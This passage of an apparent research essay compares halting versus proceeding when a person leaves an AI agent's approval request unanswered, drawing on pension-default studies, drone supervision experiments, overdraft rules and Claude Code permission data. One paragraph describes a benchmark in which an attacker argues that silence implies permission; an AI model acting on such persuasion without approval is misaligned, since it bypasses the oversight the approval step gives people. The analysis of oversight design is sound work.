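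Telephone consultations had a larger effect. Human resources staff offered to calculate how much each employee would save at different rates and could change the rate during the call. Of 469 employees assigned to receive this offer, 54 changed their rate, and 47 of those 54 had asked for help with the calculation. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the mental work of deciding how much to save. But people who asked for the calculation may already have been inclined to change, and nearly nine in ten of those assigned the offer kept their rate.

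The researchers combine this mental effort with *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate benefits and burdens. Let v be the later benefit of changing the rate, and c the effort of working out the right one. A present-biased person multiplies everything in the future by β, a number below 1. Changing the rate today is worth βv − c. Changing it next week, as judged today, is worth βv − βc, because the effort is then in the future too.

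Suppose the benefit is worth 60 minutes of someone's time, the calculation takes 45, and β is 0.7. Doing it today is worth 0.7 × 60 − 45 = −3 minutes, while doing it next week looks worth 0.7 × (60 − 45) = 10.5. The person therefore plans to do it next week, but when next week arrives the comparison comes out the same. One employee who had started at 5 per cent told the researchers that in each of the six months he had meant to change his rate.

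Employees who showed more present bias in a test with real money were more likely to stay at their default, with a difference of about 9 percentage points between people near the two ends of the range. This supports the theory, but present bias alone explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in who stayed. Blumenstock and colleagues also could not rule out a form of loss aversion in which people dislike any departure from the rate they were given. Postponement is well supported as part of the explanation, but it is probably not all of it.

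### Four kinds of silence

A person who doesn't answer an approval request may not have seen or understood it, may have put it off, or may be content with what will happen anyway. The causes of default effects apply to some of these cases much more than to others.

None of these explanations applies to a request the person never saw. Someone who doesn't know about a decision can't put it off or take the default as advice, so the timeout rule alone determines the result. The weak effect of reminders in Afghanistan is a poor guide here, because those employees already knew about their accounts. A second notification on a different device could alert someone who missed the first.

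Postponement fits the Afghan evidence best, but its strength probably depends on the timeout rule. If the agent halts on silence, answering has an immediate benefit because the agent gets back to work, and a present-biased person would discount that benefit little. In the example above, it would count for the full 60 minutes and the person would act at once. If the agent proceeds on silence, the benefit of answering is the chance of preventing later damage, which a present-biased person would discount more. The theory therefore predicts that present-biased people will put off more reviews when silence lets the action through, but nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

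People may also be slow to respond because they have other work waiting. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review code submitted by programming agents, the median review time among 400 repeat reviewers rose from 3.9 hours in their early period to 13.5 hours later on. The paper suggests a growing backlog, a lower priority for routine submissions or changes in when they arrived as possible reasons. These submissions could wait, but a 12-hour timeout would have cut off more than half of the later reviews and recorded busy reviewers as unresponsive.

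A proceed-by-default rule assumes silent acceptance, in which the person has read the request, has no objection and sees no reason to say so. This can happen when the person takes the default as advice or as the status quo. Under halt-by-default, however, the person content to do nothing is the one who wants the action stopped.

The Afghan experiment shows that silence can be a poor guide to what people want. Of the 161 employees who started at 0 per cent with no match, only 11 changed their rate during the six months. The researchers then ended all matching and required everyone to state whether they wanted to go on saving. Of those in the 0 per cent group who answered, 34 per cent said yes. Some of them may have changed their minds during the six months, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them did.

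*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tests personal assistants on this problem. In one example, an assistant accepts an invitation for the user and says it will accept future ones whenever the calendar is free. In one version, the user agrees. In the other, the user ignores the remark and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When another invitation arrives months later, the benchmark counts accepting directly as correct in the first version and asking as correct in the second. Independent human annotators agreed with the benchmark's answers in 88 per cent of cases.

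European law treats silence similarly. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) explains that under data protection law, mere silence or inactivity does not express a person's will. Under the Vienna Convention on international sales, silence alone does not amount to acceptance of an offer either.

The mental effort that Blumenstock and colleagues identified is the natural explanation for silence when the person has not understood the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that 31 of them involve uninformative approval prompts, which showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and reading the prompt carefully would not reveal any danger in that code.

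A person in this position can stay silent, and under proceed-by-default the script then runs. Under halt-by-default, confusion may instead lead to a quick yes, because that is the easiest way to get the agent moving. The Afghan consultation suggests that doing the difficult part of the thinking for the person and showing the consequences of each choice could help in both cases. It moved about one employee in nine, so the benefit may be modest.

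### How an agent's request differs from a pension form

A default study that follows a single choice cannot capture the effects of an agent's repeated requests. The Afghan employees made one decision about one account, while Anthropic describes developers who make dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Repetition gives people a chance to learn what silence does, which a new employee with a pension form doesn't have. It also gives them a reason to get rid of the requests. In 80 of the 290 reports on agents and files, users had allowed all actions without prompts, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session.

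Approval requests also expire much sooner than enrolment decisions. About 35 per cent of Roshan's employees in Afghanistan changed their contribution rate during an enrolment period of just over two weeks, and 41 per cent had changed it by the end of February. If Roshan had fixed the rates five minutes after announcing them, hardly anyone would have changed theirs. Nearly everyone who started at 5 per cent would have contributed and nearly everyone who started at 0 would not, so the default effect would have been close to 100 percentage points instead of 40. With very short timeouts, the size of the default effect mostly depends on how many people have time to answer.

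A deadline can also counter procrastination. Someone who keeps delaying because tomorrow looks better has to decide by the deadline, provided they know about it and still think answering is worth the effort. A request that stays open indefinitely doesn't create this pressure. Cancelling an unanswered request at a deadline and leaving it open may therefore produce different response rates, although both halt the action.

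The Afghan employees decided about their own pay, but an agent's actions can also affect other people, as when it emails a customer, changes a colleague's files or accepts an invitation from a host who will then expect a guest. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no reliable difference in default effects between choices that mainly benefit the chooser and choices that mainly benefit others, so people may be no more careful when an action affects someone else. Even if the user's silence means agreement, it doesn't mean that a customer or colleague who never saw the request has agreed too.

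Researchers who study defaults usually make sure people know about the choice. Roshan's employees sat through an hour of training and received a personal card with their rate and a telephone number. An agent's user gets less help with a single request and may never receive the notification. Donor registers are closer to the agent case, because many people never learn what the law presumes about them.

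### Has anyone tested a timeout default directly?

Several preprints up to November 2026 study related questions, but apparently none directly tests whether default effects carry over to timeouts. A relevant study may still exist in medical or engineering journals.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions. The four groups saw different information about the action and its consequences, but silence was not one of the outcomes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares a person who approves every action, a model that handles some of them, and rules that the user writes beforehand. The comparison varies who decides but does not address what happens when the person deciding is away.

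*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two rules. In its survey, people see an assistant that schedules study sessions, either asking first or acting first and telling the user afterwards, and say which they consider appropriate. Acting first resembles proceeding with a timeout of zero, because the user cannot object before the session appears in the calendar, although they can delete it later.

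Other studies test the agent rather than the person. In the standing-policy study of *DelegationBench* (2026), models that asked for permission received an approval, a denial or an approval with changes. No model took a denied action in 268 valid trials, so current models seem to respect explicit denials. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) includes a harder case where the task is urgent, the responsible person is unavailable and the approval is pending or has timed out. An attacker tries to persuade the agent that the lack of a reply implies permission. The agent passes if it keeps observing, recommending or asking for confirmation, and fails if it acts. This tests whether an agent obeys a halting rule under pressure, which matters wherever the rule is only an instruction to the model.

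In the closest experiment with people, described in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, 12 participants each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. With the most automated of four displays, the computer armed and fired weapons once the rules of engagement were met, unless the operator vetoed the action. A box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand to allow the veto. This is proceed-by-default with a very short timeout, and Cummings and Mitchell report that operators who used it showed signs of automation bias, which means going along with the computer too readily.

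The experiment never had the computer propose to fire and wait for consent, so it cannot isolate the effect of whether silence means yes or no. Earlier work by Ruff and colleagues, summarised by Cummings and Mitchell, did compare waiting for consent with acting unless vetoed. In one study, operators performed better and understood the situation better when the computer waited for consent, but a later study found no difference. In all this work the operator was at the controls throughout, whereas an AI agent's user may be asleep when it asks for approval.

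### What the rule does when behaviour stays the same

Counting harmful and harmless requests separately makes the arithmetic of unanswered requests more informative. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 approval requests, of which 20 are harmful. The response rate is again r, and is the same for harmful and harmless requests. Of the requests they answer, the person approves all the harmless ones and refuses a share c of the harmful ones, called the catch rate.

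Under halt-by-default, a harmful action runs only if the person answers and fails to catch it, so the number of harmful actions that run is 20 × r × (1 − c). Proceed-by-default also runs the unanswered ones, adding 20 × (1 − r). Halting blocks 980 × (1 − r) harmless actions that proceeding would allow. The table uses a catch rate of 0.5 and the much lower 0.136 that Anthropic measured with paid testers.

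| Rule | Response rate r | Catch rate c | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14 | 0 |
| Halt | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 392 |
| Proceed | 0.6 | 0.136 | 18.4 | 0 |
| Halt | 0.6 | 0.136 | 10.4 | 392 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 0.136 | 15.6 | 98 |

At either catch rate, halting prevents eight more harmful actions than proceeding, one for each harmful request left unanswered. Better review reduces the harm under both rules but does not change the gap.

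Halting stops those eight harmful actions but also blocks 392 harmless ones, or 49 for each harmful one. This ratio is the same at any response rate below 1, because the requests include 980 harmless ones and 20 harmful ones. If people behave the same way under both rules, halting is worth it when the average harmful action does more than 49 times as much damage as blocking the average harmless one. Deleting a production database easily does that much damage. Halting probably isn't worth it if the harmful actions are misnamed files and each halt wastes a night of somebody's work. The ratio rises quickly as harmful requests become rarer, reaching 999 to 1 when only one request in 1,000 is harmful.

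In the last row of the table, raising the response rate from 0.6 to 0.9 under halting allows 294 more harmless actions but also about five more harmful ones, because a person who misses most dangers now approves requests that the timeout used to stop. The person would need a catch rate of about 0.42 to answer 90 per cent of requests and keep the number of harmful actions at 10.4. Under proceeding, a higher response rate reduces harmful actions, because every request would go through anyway and each answer is a chance to stop a harmful one. But with a catch rate of 0.136, raising the response rate to 0.9 only reduces harmful actions from 18.4 to 17.6.

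The assumption that people answer harmful and harmless requests equally often may well be wrong. They could answer an alarming command faster but leave an obscure one unanswered because they can't tell what it does. If people answered only 30 per cent of harmful requests, the gap between the rules would grow from eight harmful actions to 14.

### What the rule does to behaviour

The calculation so far shows the *mechanical effect* of a timeout default, which is the difference the default makes when r and c stay fixed. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) shows this effect in robot software. With an approval gate, the system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without the gate all such requests went ahead. The experiment drew the approvals at random, so it involved no people whose behaviour could change.

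A timeout default may also have a *behavioural effect*, by changing how often people answer and how well they review. This effect could be large enough to reverse the ranking of the two rules. Suppose that halting puts people under pressure to keep the agent moving, so they answer 90 per cent of requests but catch only 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones they answer. Suppose that under proceeding they answer 60 per cent, but review more carefully and catch half. Of 20 harmful actions, 15.6 then run under halting and 14 under proceeding. The opposite pattern is just as easy to imagine. If proceeding lets people stop looking, and they answer 20 per cent of requests and catch 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones they answer, 19.5 of the 20 harmful actions run.

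Simulations cannot decide between these cases without data on people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares policies for when an agent should ask, using a model of approval fatigue in which every prompt makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the policies changes with the assumed strength of the fatigue, so the paper treats the result as a test of how much the assumptions matter. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, specifies only that a timeout "follows the safe default defined by policy". It leaves the choice of default to whoever deploys the system, but which default is safer depends partly on how people respond to it.

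## Does proceeding on silence make people pay less attention?

Economists have a reason to expect people to look less carefully when silence lets an action go ahead. Reading a request takes effort, which is worthwhile only if it might change the outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, proceeding is right for 98 per cent of requests and halting for 2 per cent. People gain little from checking a default that is nearly always right, so they can be expected to read far less when silence means proceeding than when it means halting.

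That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a person can also approve a request without reading it. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that a reader catches, D the damage from a harmful action and B the benefit of a harmless one. Under proceed-by-default, reading a request prevents an average of h × c × D in damage. Under halt-by-default, a careful answer is worth (1 − h) × B − h × (1 − c) × D on average and an unread approval is worth (1 − h) × B − h × D, so reading before approving again adds h × c × D.

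Suppose a harmless action saves 10 minutes, a harmful one takes 200 minutes to repair, and a careful reader catches half of the harmful ones and never refuses a harmless one. Under halting, approving without reading saves 5.8 minutes on average, and reading first saves another 2. Under proceeding, reading also saves 2 minutes. Halting therefore gives people a strong reason to answer but no extra reason to read. If the possible damage is so large that approving without reading is worse than not answering, reading is less useful under halting than under proceeding, because the person can avoid the damage by doing nothing.

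Halting on silence could still improve review in practice. Someone who has to answer must open the request, and may well read it once it is open. Few people make this calculation, so answering the question requires experiments.

### The drop-out effect

Caplin and Martin (2017), in *Defaults and Attention*, studied what happens when policymakers try to prevent mistakes by making a good option the default. They were concerned about a *drop-out effect*, in which people accept the default hastily, with little thought about whether it suits them. Their experiment used response time as a proxy for attention, and they found that dropping out can cancel the whole benefit of a high-quality default.

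A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a default is right 20 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of people ignore it and work out the answer themselves, and those people are right 85 per cent of the time. Overall, 78.5 per cent of decisions are right. Then the default improves to being right 70 per cent of the time, and only 40 per cent of people still work out the answer. The overall figure falls to 76 per cent, even though the default is better and the people who work out the answer are still right 85 per cent of the time.

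Response time is an imperfect measure of attention, since a distracted person can answer as slowly as a careful one. Dropping out may also be sensible, because someone who saves effort without making more mistakes is better off. Caplin and Martin used a model in which attention takes effort to find the conditions under which dropping out is rational, and reported moderate evidence that those conditions held. This defence is weaker for an agent's requests when the mistakes harm other people.

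### What people stop learning

A person who checks a request learns something that may also help colleagues. Carlin, Gervais and Manso (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Information Production, and Financial Decision Making*, modelled this kind of learning among people making financial decisions. An earlier working paper, *Libertarian Paternalism, Information Sharing, and Financial Decision-Making* (2010), gives the derivation.

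In the model, each person's best choice is the sum of a part shared by everyone, with variance Σg, and a personal part, with variance Σt. People lose the square of the distance between their actual choice and their best one. A planner knows the shared part and can reveal it by setting a default. People can also investigate for themselves. Someone who exerts effort e loses ce²/2 and discovers their own best choice with probability e + αē, where ē is the average effort in the population and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much people learn from one another.

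Without a default, an uninformed person expects to lose Σg + Σt, and the best level of effort is (Σg + Σt)/c. With a default, the expected loss is only Σt, and the best level of effort falls to Σt/c. If V is the uninformed person's expected loss in either case, total welfare is −V + (1 + 2α)V²/(2c). A default reduces V, which helps people who remain uninformed but also shrinks the second term, which reflects the gains from investigating and sharing.

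For example, when Σg = 1, Σt = 9 and c = 21, and sharing is strong (α = 0.9), the default reduces the chance that a person finds their best choice from 90 to 81 per cent. The average loss, including effort, rises from 3.3 to 3.6. With the same values but no sharing (α = 0), the default lowers the average loss from 7.6 to 7.1. Under the model's assumptions, a default can reduce welfare only if α is above 0.5.

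A programmer who works alone with an agent is close to the model's case where people don't share what they learn, and there a good default helps. On a team whose members learn the codebase partly from each other's reviews, the lost learning could matter more. The comparison is loose because people in the model choose for themselves when there is no default, and nothing in it corresponds to halting. The basic model also assumes that people know how much to trust the planner. When Carlin and colleagues changed the model so that people trusted the planner too much, those people investigated less than they should, and the case for a default became weaker.

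### Where the attention goes

People may use the attention they save on one decision for another. In *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2019) asked participants to remember a number for 30 seconds. During that time, participants could also work on a second task, deciding which of three sums was largest. If they did nothing, the software submitted an option it had picked at random. Participants could see the sums only while they held down a key, so the researchers could measure how long they looked.

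When the number was hard to remember, participants ended up with the default 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it was easy. They ignored the sums completely in 32 per cent of rounds with a hard number and 2.5 per cent with an easy one. The default was right only about a third of the time, so participants relied on it because they were busy remembering the number, not because it was a good choice.

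The published version of the study, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch's *Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers* (2022), also covers attempts to draw people's attention back. Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht's *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)* (2023) reproduced all the main results from the original data. Keeping the sums permanently on screen, with the default still in force, reduced the share of choices that matched the default from 56 to 42 per cent and raised correct answers from 60 to 70 per cent. But participants did slightly worse at remembering numbers, and their total earnings did not change. Whether the gains and losses cancel out depends on how much the researchers paid for each task, but the result shows that drawing attention to one decision can make people do worse at another task.

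Participants also paid more attention when the stakes were higher. They completely ignored the sums in 31 per cent of rounds at the lowest reward, but only 12 per cent at the highest. Higher rewards made them less likely to stay with wrong defaults, but did not reliably change how often they stayed with correct ones. People can evidently save their attention for important decisions when they know in advance which ones are important.

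In a later study, *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, the same researchers tested whether a good default frees attention for other work (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024). In each of ten 60-second rounds, 840 participants could switch freely between a memory game and a problem with five possible answers. If they did not choose an answer, one of the five took effect by default. This default was right 20 per cent of the time for one group and 80 per cent for another, and the researchers told participants how reliable it was.

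The better default reduced the time people spent on the problem by 26 per cent, but correct answers rose from 73.6 to 87.0 per cent and earnings from the memory game rose by 22 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from the problem that had the default for the quarter of participants with the least spare mental capacity, and from the memory game for the quarter with the most. This is the best evidence that a default can help people do something else better, and the 60-second limit makes the study's conditions unusually close to an agent's timeout.

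The average doesn't show how often people correct the default when it is wrong, which matters for oversight. If participants always got the right answer when the default was right, the averages would imply that they corrected about 67 per cent of wrong defaults in the first group and 35 per cent in the second. These are the lowest rates consistent with the averages, so the real difference may be smaller. But a better default can raise the share of correct decisions even while people correct a smaller share of its errors. That trade-off was worthwhile in the experiment, where a missed error cost 30 cents, but it would not be if a missed error deleted a production database.

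### Veto windows in supervised automation

Engineers have considered a similar choice since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 5, the computer carries out its proposed action if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action and then goes ahead. At level 7, it acts and tells the person afterwards. Engineers often call level 5 *management by consent*, which corresponds to halt-by-default, and level 6 *management by exception*, which corresponds to proceed-by-default.

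The scale ranks how much the computer does on its own, not how closely the person is watching. A 30-second veto window for an operator at a control desk and an eight-hour window that runs while the user sleeps could both count as level 6. The operator has at least a chance to use the veto, but the sleeping user doesn't, so the second system is in effect at level 7.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), the drone study that favoured consent over exception, also tested manual control and found that consent outperformed it too. Having people do more of the work themselves did not improve the whole system's performance.

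In the four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, management by exception gave the best performance on several measures, but operators using it also had more of the worst errors, in which a drone killed friendly forces. This is weak evidence on its own, because such errors are rare and, with 12 participants, a few of them can change the comparison. The pattern would be expected if operators relied on a computer that was usually right, since they would handle ordinary targets faster but miss more of the cases where they needed to step in.

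People may later need some of the saved effort to catch up. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell use a simulation to predict how many drones one operator can handle. The model includes three kinds of delay. A drone may wait while the operator works out what to do, while the operator deals with other drones, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help. Including all three reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67 per cent.

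Management by exception should remove most of the waiting for instructions and the queues between drones. Even so, in the model, loss of situation awareness alone reduced predicted capacity by 36 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how many bad actions an operator would miss, but it suggests that a person who steps in only occasionally needs time to understand what has been happening. A veto window that allows just enough time to read the request may therefore be too short.

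### How attention changes with use

Nobody appears to have run veto experiments with AI agents, and an hour in a laboratory would be too short to show what people learn from ignoring requests. If 2 per cent of an agent's requests are harmful, a user who ignores 34 of them has about an even chance that none of them does damage. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the user can ignore about 690 with the same chance. At that rate, someone who receives 100 requests a day could stop reading them for a week and see nothing go wrong.

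Growing trust is partly justified, because a long record without errors is evidence that the agent is reliable. But this evidence is weaker when the user is unlikely to notice errors. If an agent deletes a file that nobody needs until next year, a user who reads nothing will count the deletion as another success. Halting does not prevent this if the user approves every request unread, though it still makes the user take part in each decision.

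In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on how people monitor automation. They described *complacency* as insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and found it mainly when people had other tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave participants several flight tasks while an automated system watched the engines for faults. Participants became much worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, participants noticed failures well in both conditions. Altmann and colleagues found the same dependence on workload with their random default. This suggests that the main risk of proceeding by default arises when users are busy, which is also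 when they are most likely to want that default.

A reviewer who lets most requests pass also gets less practice at judging them. The best-known recent evidence that skills decline in this way comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

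The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. It covered 19 experienced doctors over a short period, so it can't show whether beginners would lose skill faster or whether the doctors would regain theirs. The AI system drew attention to parts of an image, but the doctor still had to decide what to do, so there was no veto window. If relying on the system made the doctors worse at searching for themselves, a user who approves every request on an agent's recommendation could lose skill in the same way. The study therefore supports a general concern about depending on AI more than it supports either timeout default.

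### When fewer demands help

The strongest argument for proceeding on silence is that people have limited attention and should spend it on the requests that matter. Requiring an answer to every request can cause approval fatigue, while letting people ignore routine requests leaves them more time for dangerous ones. The 2024 experiment by Altmann and colleagues offers some evidence for this, since participants with a good default used the time they saved.

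Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, two of them harmful, and its user has an hour to review them. If the user answers all of them, each gets 36 seconds. If the agent proceeds on silence, the user can spend six minutes on each of the ten that look most dangerous and leave the rest unanswered. Assume that the user catches 15 per cent of harmful requests in 36 seconds and 60 per cent in six minutes. Answering everything then catches an average of 0.3 harmful requests a day. Reviewing only ten catches an average of 1.2 if both harmful requests are among them, but 0.12 if the user picks the ten at random. Reviewing ten catches more than answering everything only if those ten contain, on average, more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

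That may be easy when the danger is obvious, as with a command to delete a database, but it is much harder when the request is to run a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. Participants in the reward experiments knew how much each decision was worth before they looked at it, but an agent's user often has to read a request closely to find out whether it matters. A risk label could help if whoever produces it can recognise the dangerous cases. If the agent labels its own requests, it may mislabel the actions whose effects it has misunderstood.

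The user also has to spend the saved attention on oversight. In the laboratory, the researchers paid people for both tasks and made both available within one click. An agent's user may instead spend the time on a meeting or another project, which can be a good use of the day but won't increase the number of harmful requests the user catches.

Developers can get much of the same benefit without treating silence as approval. They can let an agent take low-risk actions without asking, but require it to get approval for the others and halt if no answer comes. The user then has fewer requests to read. This approach also depends on sorting actions correctly, because a harmful action misclassified as low-risk goes ahead without warning. A veto window is most useful for low-risk actions, because it gives the user a chance to stop something the agent would otherwise have done unannounced.

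## Does halting on silence keep people engaged?

Halting on silence might keep people more involved than a veto window, which lets them ignore a request. If the agent stops until somebody answers, whoever wants the work done has to come back and look. Contract lawyers have a well-developed version of this argument. Most of the evidence on how halting works in practice comes from Claude Code, which until recently stopped and asked before most risky steps.

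### Penalty defaults

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that when a contract leaves something out, courts should sometimes fill the gap with a rule that at least one party dislikes. A common view was that courts should instead choose whatever most parties would have wanted. Under a rule that a party dislikes, which Ayres and Gertner called a *penalty default*, that party has to speak up before signing to get something else, and this reveals information that would otherwise stay hidden.

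Under American sales law, for example, a court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. This in effect sets the quantity to zero, which neither the buyer nor the seller wants, so they have a reason to write it down. They can do so with almost no effort, whereas a judge would have to reconstruct the quantity long afterwards.

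Halting by default resembles the zero quantity in that nothing happens if the user stays silent. That rarely suits someone who started the agent to get something done, so the theory predicts a high response rate. But while a buyer who writes down a quantity supplies the information the court would have lacked, a user who presses "yes" shows only that they want the agent to carry on, which was fairly clear when they gave it the task.

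Penalty defaults also work best when they put pressure on the party who knows more. Under an old English rule, a carrier who delivers a mill's machine part late owes only the losses it could have foreseen. A miller who could suffer unusually large losses has to say so beforehand to recover them, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. An agent's user knows how much the database matters, but often knows less than the agent about what a command will do to it. Halting can push the user to answer without giving them that information.

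### Slippery defaults

People can also opt out of an unwelcome default without thinking much about the alternative. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) calls a default *slippery* if fewer people stay with it than its designers intended. Her main example is an overdraft rule that US banking regulators introduced in 2010.

Banks had been letting customers overdraw with a debit card or at a cash machine, and charging an average of $27 each time. A customer who overdrew by $20 and repaid it after a week was in effect paying annual interest of about 7,000 per cent. In 2006, the 14 per cent of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90 per cent of all overdraft fees. Under the new rule, banks could charge for these overdrafts only if the customer had agreed beforehand. If the customer hadn't agreed, the bank declined the payment, which is the equivalent of an agent halting by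 default. But a customer had to agree only once, and the agreement covered every later transaction.

The regulators cited the research on pension enrolment and expected most people to stay with the default. By the end of 2010, customers had agreed to the charges on only 15 per cent of all accounts in an official sample of large banks. Customers who overdrew often had more need of the default but were less likely to keep it. Among those who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, 45 per cent had agreed to the charges, and at the banks with the highest rates 66 per cent had.

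In a 2012 survey, more than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. This weakens the explanation that frequent overdrafters agreed to overdraft coverage simply because they valued it. Willis attributes the gap between what people said and what they did largely to the banks, which made agreeing very easy by sending out stamped cards with a single box to tick, putting a button on the cash machine and telephoning frequent overdrafters at home.

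Banks also repeated the offer to customers who had refused it. In a survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty per cent said one reason was to avoid a fee for declined card payments, although no such fee existed.

Willis concludes that a default set by policymakers will not hold when a motivated firm opposes it and has access to the customer, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Pension enrolment worked better because employers and pension providers generally gain when employees join.

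Most of these conditions are present when an agent asks for approval. The vendor writes the prompt and chooses its buttons. Shell commands are hard to read, and few users have decided how much risk to accept. The vendor's motives are more mixed than the banks', because it gains when its agent runs longer without interruption but loses customers' trust if the agent destroys their work. Anthropic also set the approval rule itself, so it could change the rule instead of persuading users one by one to abandon it.

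### How users get rid of the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) calls the product's existing permissions "purposefully conservative" because every file change and shell command needed approval. Users could not start a large task and walk away, and some switched off the checks entirely. Clicking "don't ask again" removed a whole class of future prompts, much as agreeing once stopped the marketing for a bank customer.

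Anthropic later reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written an *allow-rule* for shell commands, a standing instruction that lets commands of a certain kind run without approval. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule, so either almost half of users or about a quarter had given the agent nearly free use of the shell.

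The share with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 per cent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Users may not have known how much they were allowing. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue that when getting informed is difficult, people may leave a default without finding out what they are giving up, rather than stay with it. They call this *uninformed opt-out*. A user tired of approving Python scripts could easily write a rule that covers far more than the scripts they had in mind.

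Bypass mode can also be a sensible choice inside a sandbox, where prompts add little protection, and Anthropic does not report how many bypass sessions ran in one. A few heavy users could account for many of the sessions. The figures also lack a comparison group that never had prompts, so they cannot show how many users chose bypass mode because of the prompts and how many wanted an unsupervised agent from the start.

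These exits weaken halting even if people otherwise behave the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with a response rate of 0.6, halting stopped eight of the 20 harmful actions because nobody answered. If a quarter of the harmful actions came up in bypass mode, five would run without a prompt, and halting on silence would stop only six of the other 15. A study that measured only the remaining prompts would miss this loss.

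### What happens to the remaining prompts

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March, gave the figure as 93 per cent, but the two may cover different users or periods. Both figures are consistent with *approval fatigue*, a decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests, but they don't prove it, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent.

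The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Claude Code waits for an answer to both, so the timeout default cannot explain the difference. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so people probably find it easier to understand and have stronger opinions about it. Many of the rejections may be requests for a different approach, so the rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous plans people would catch. But it suggests that users can still be critical of some requests while approving others almost automatically.

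To test whether people notice dangerous permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused.

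The researchers also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The reported totals allow a full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 5 per cent of the commands the classifier missed, so they were even worse at catching dangerous commands it missed than at spotting danger in general. With more than 1,000 testers, chance alone would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two percentage points either way.

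It is harder to judge how well the testers represent people who use an agent for their own work. They had no database to lose, which could have made them careless, but people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The experiment shows that people can answer a prompt without scrutinizing it much. It doesn't show whether the testers would have read more or less if silence had let the command run, because they all worked under the rule that silence halted it.

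Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been tired, or 50 harmless prompts may have taught them to expect another harmless one. A break would help a tired reviewer but might do little for someone who had learned that prompts are safe. People who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the start, for example by working quickly and approving without reading. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

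### Harm in real sessions

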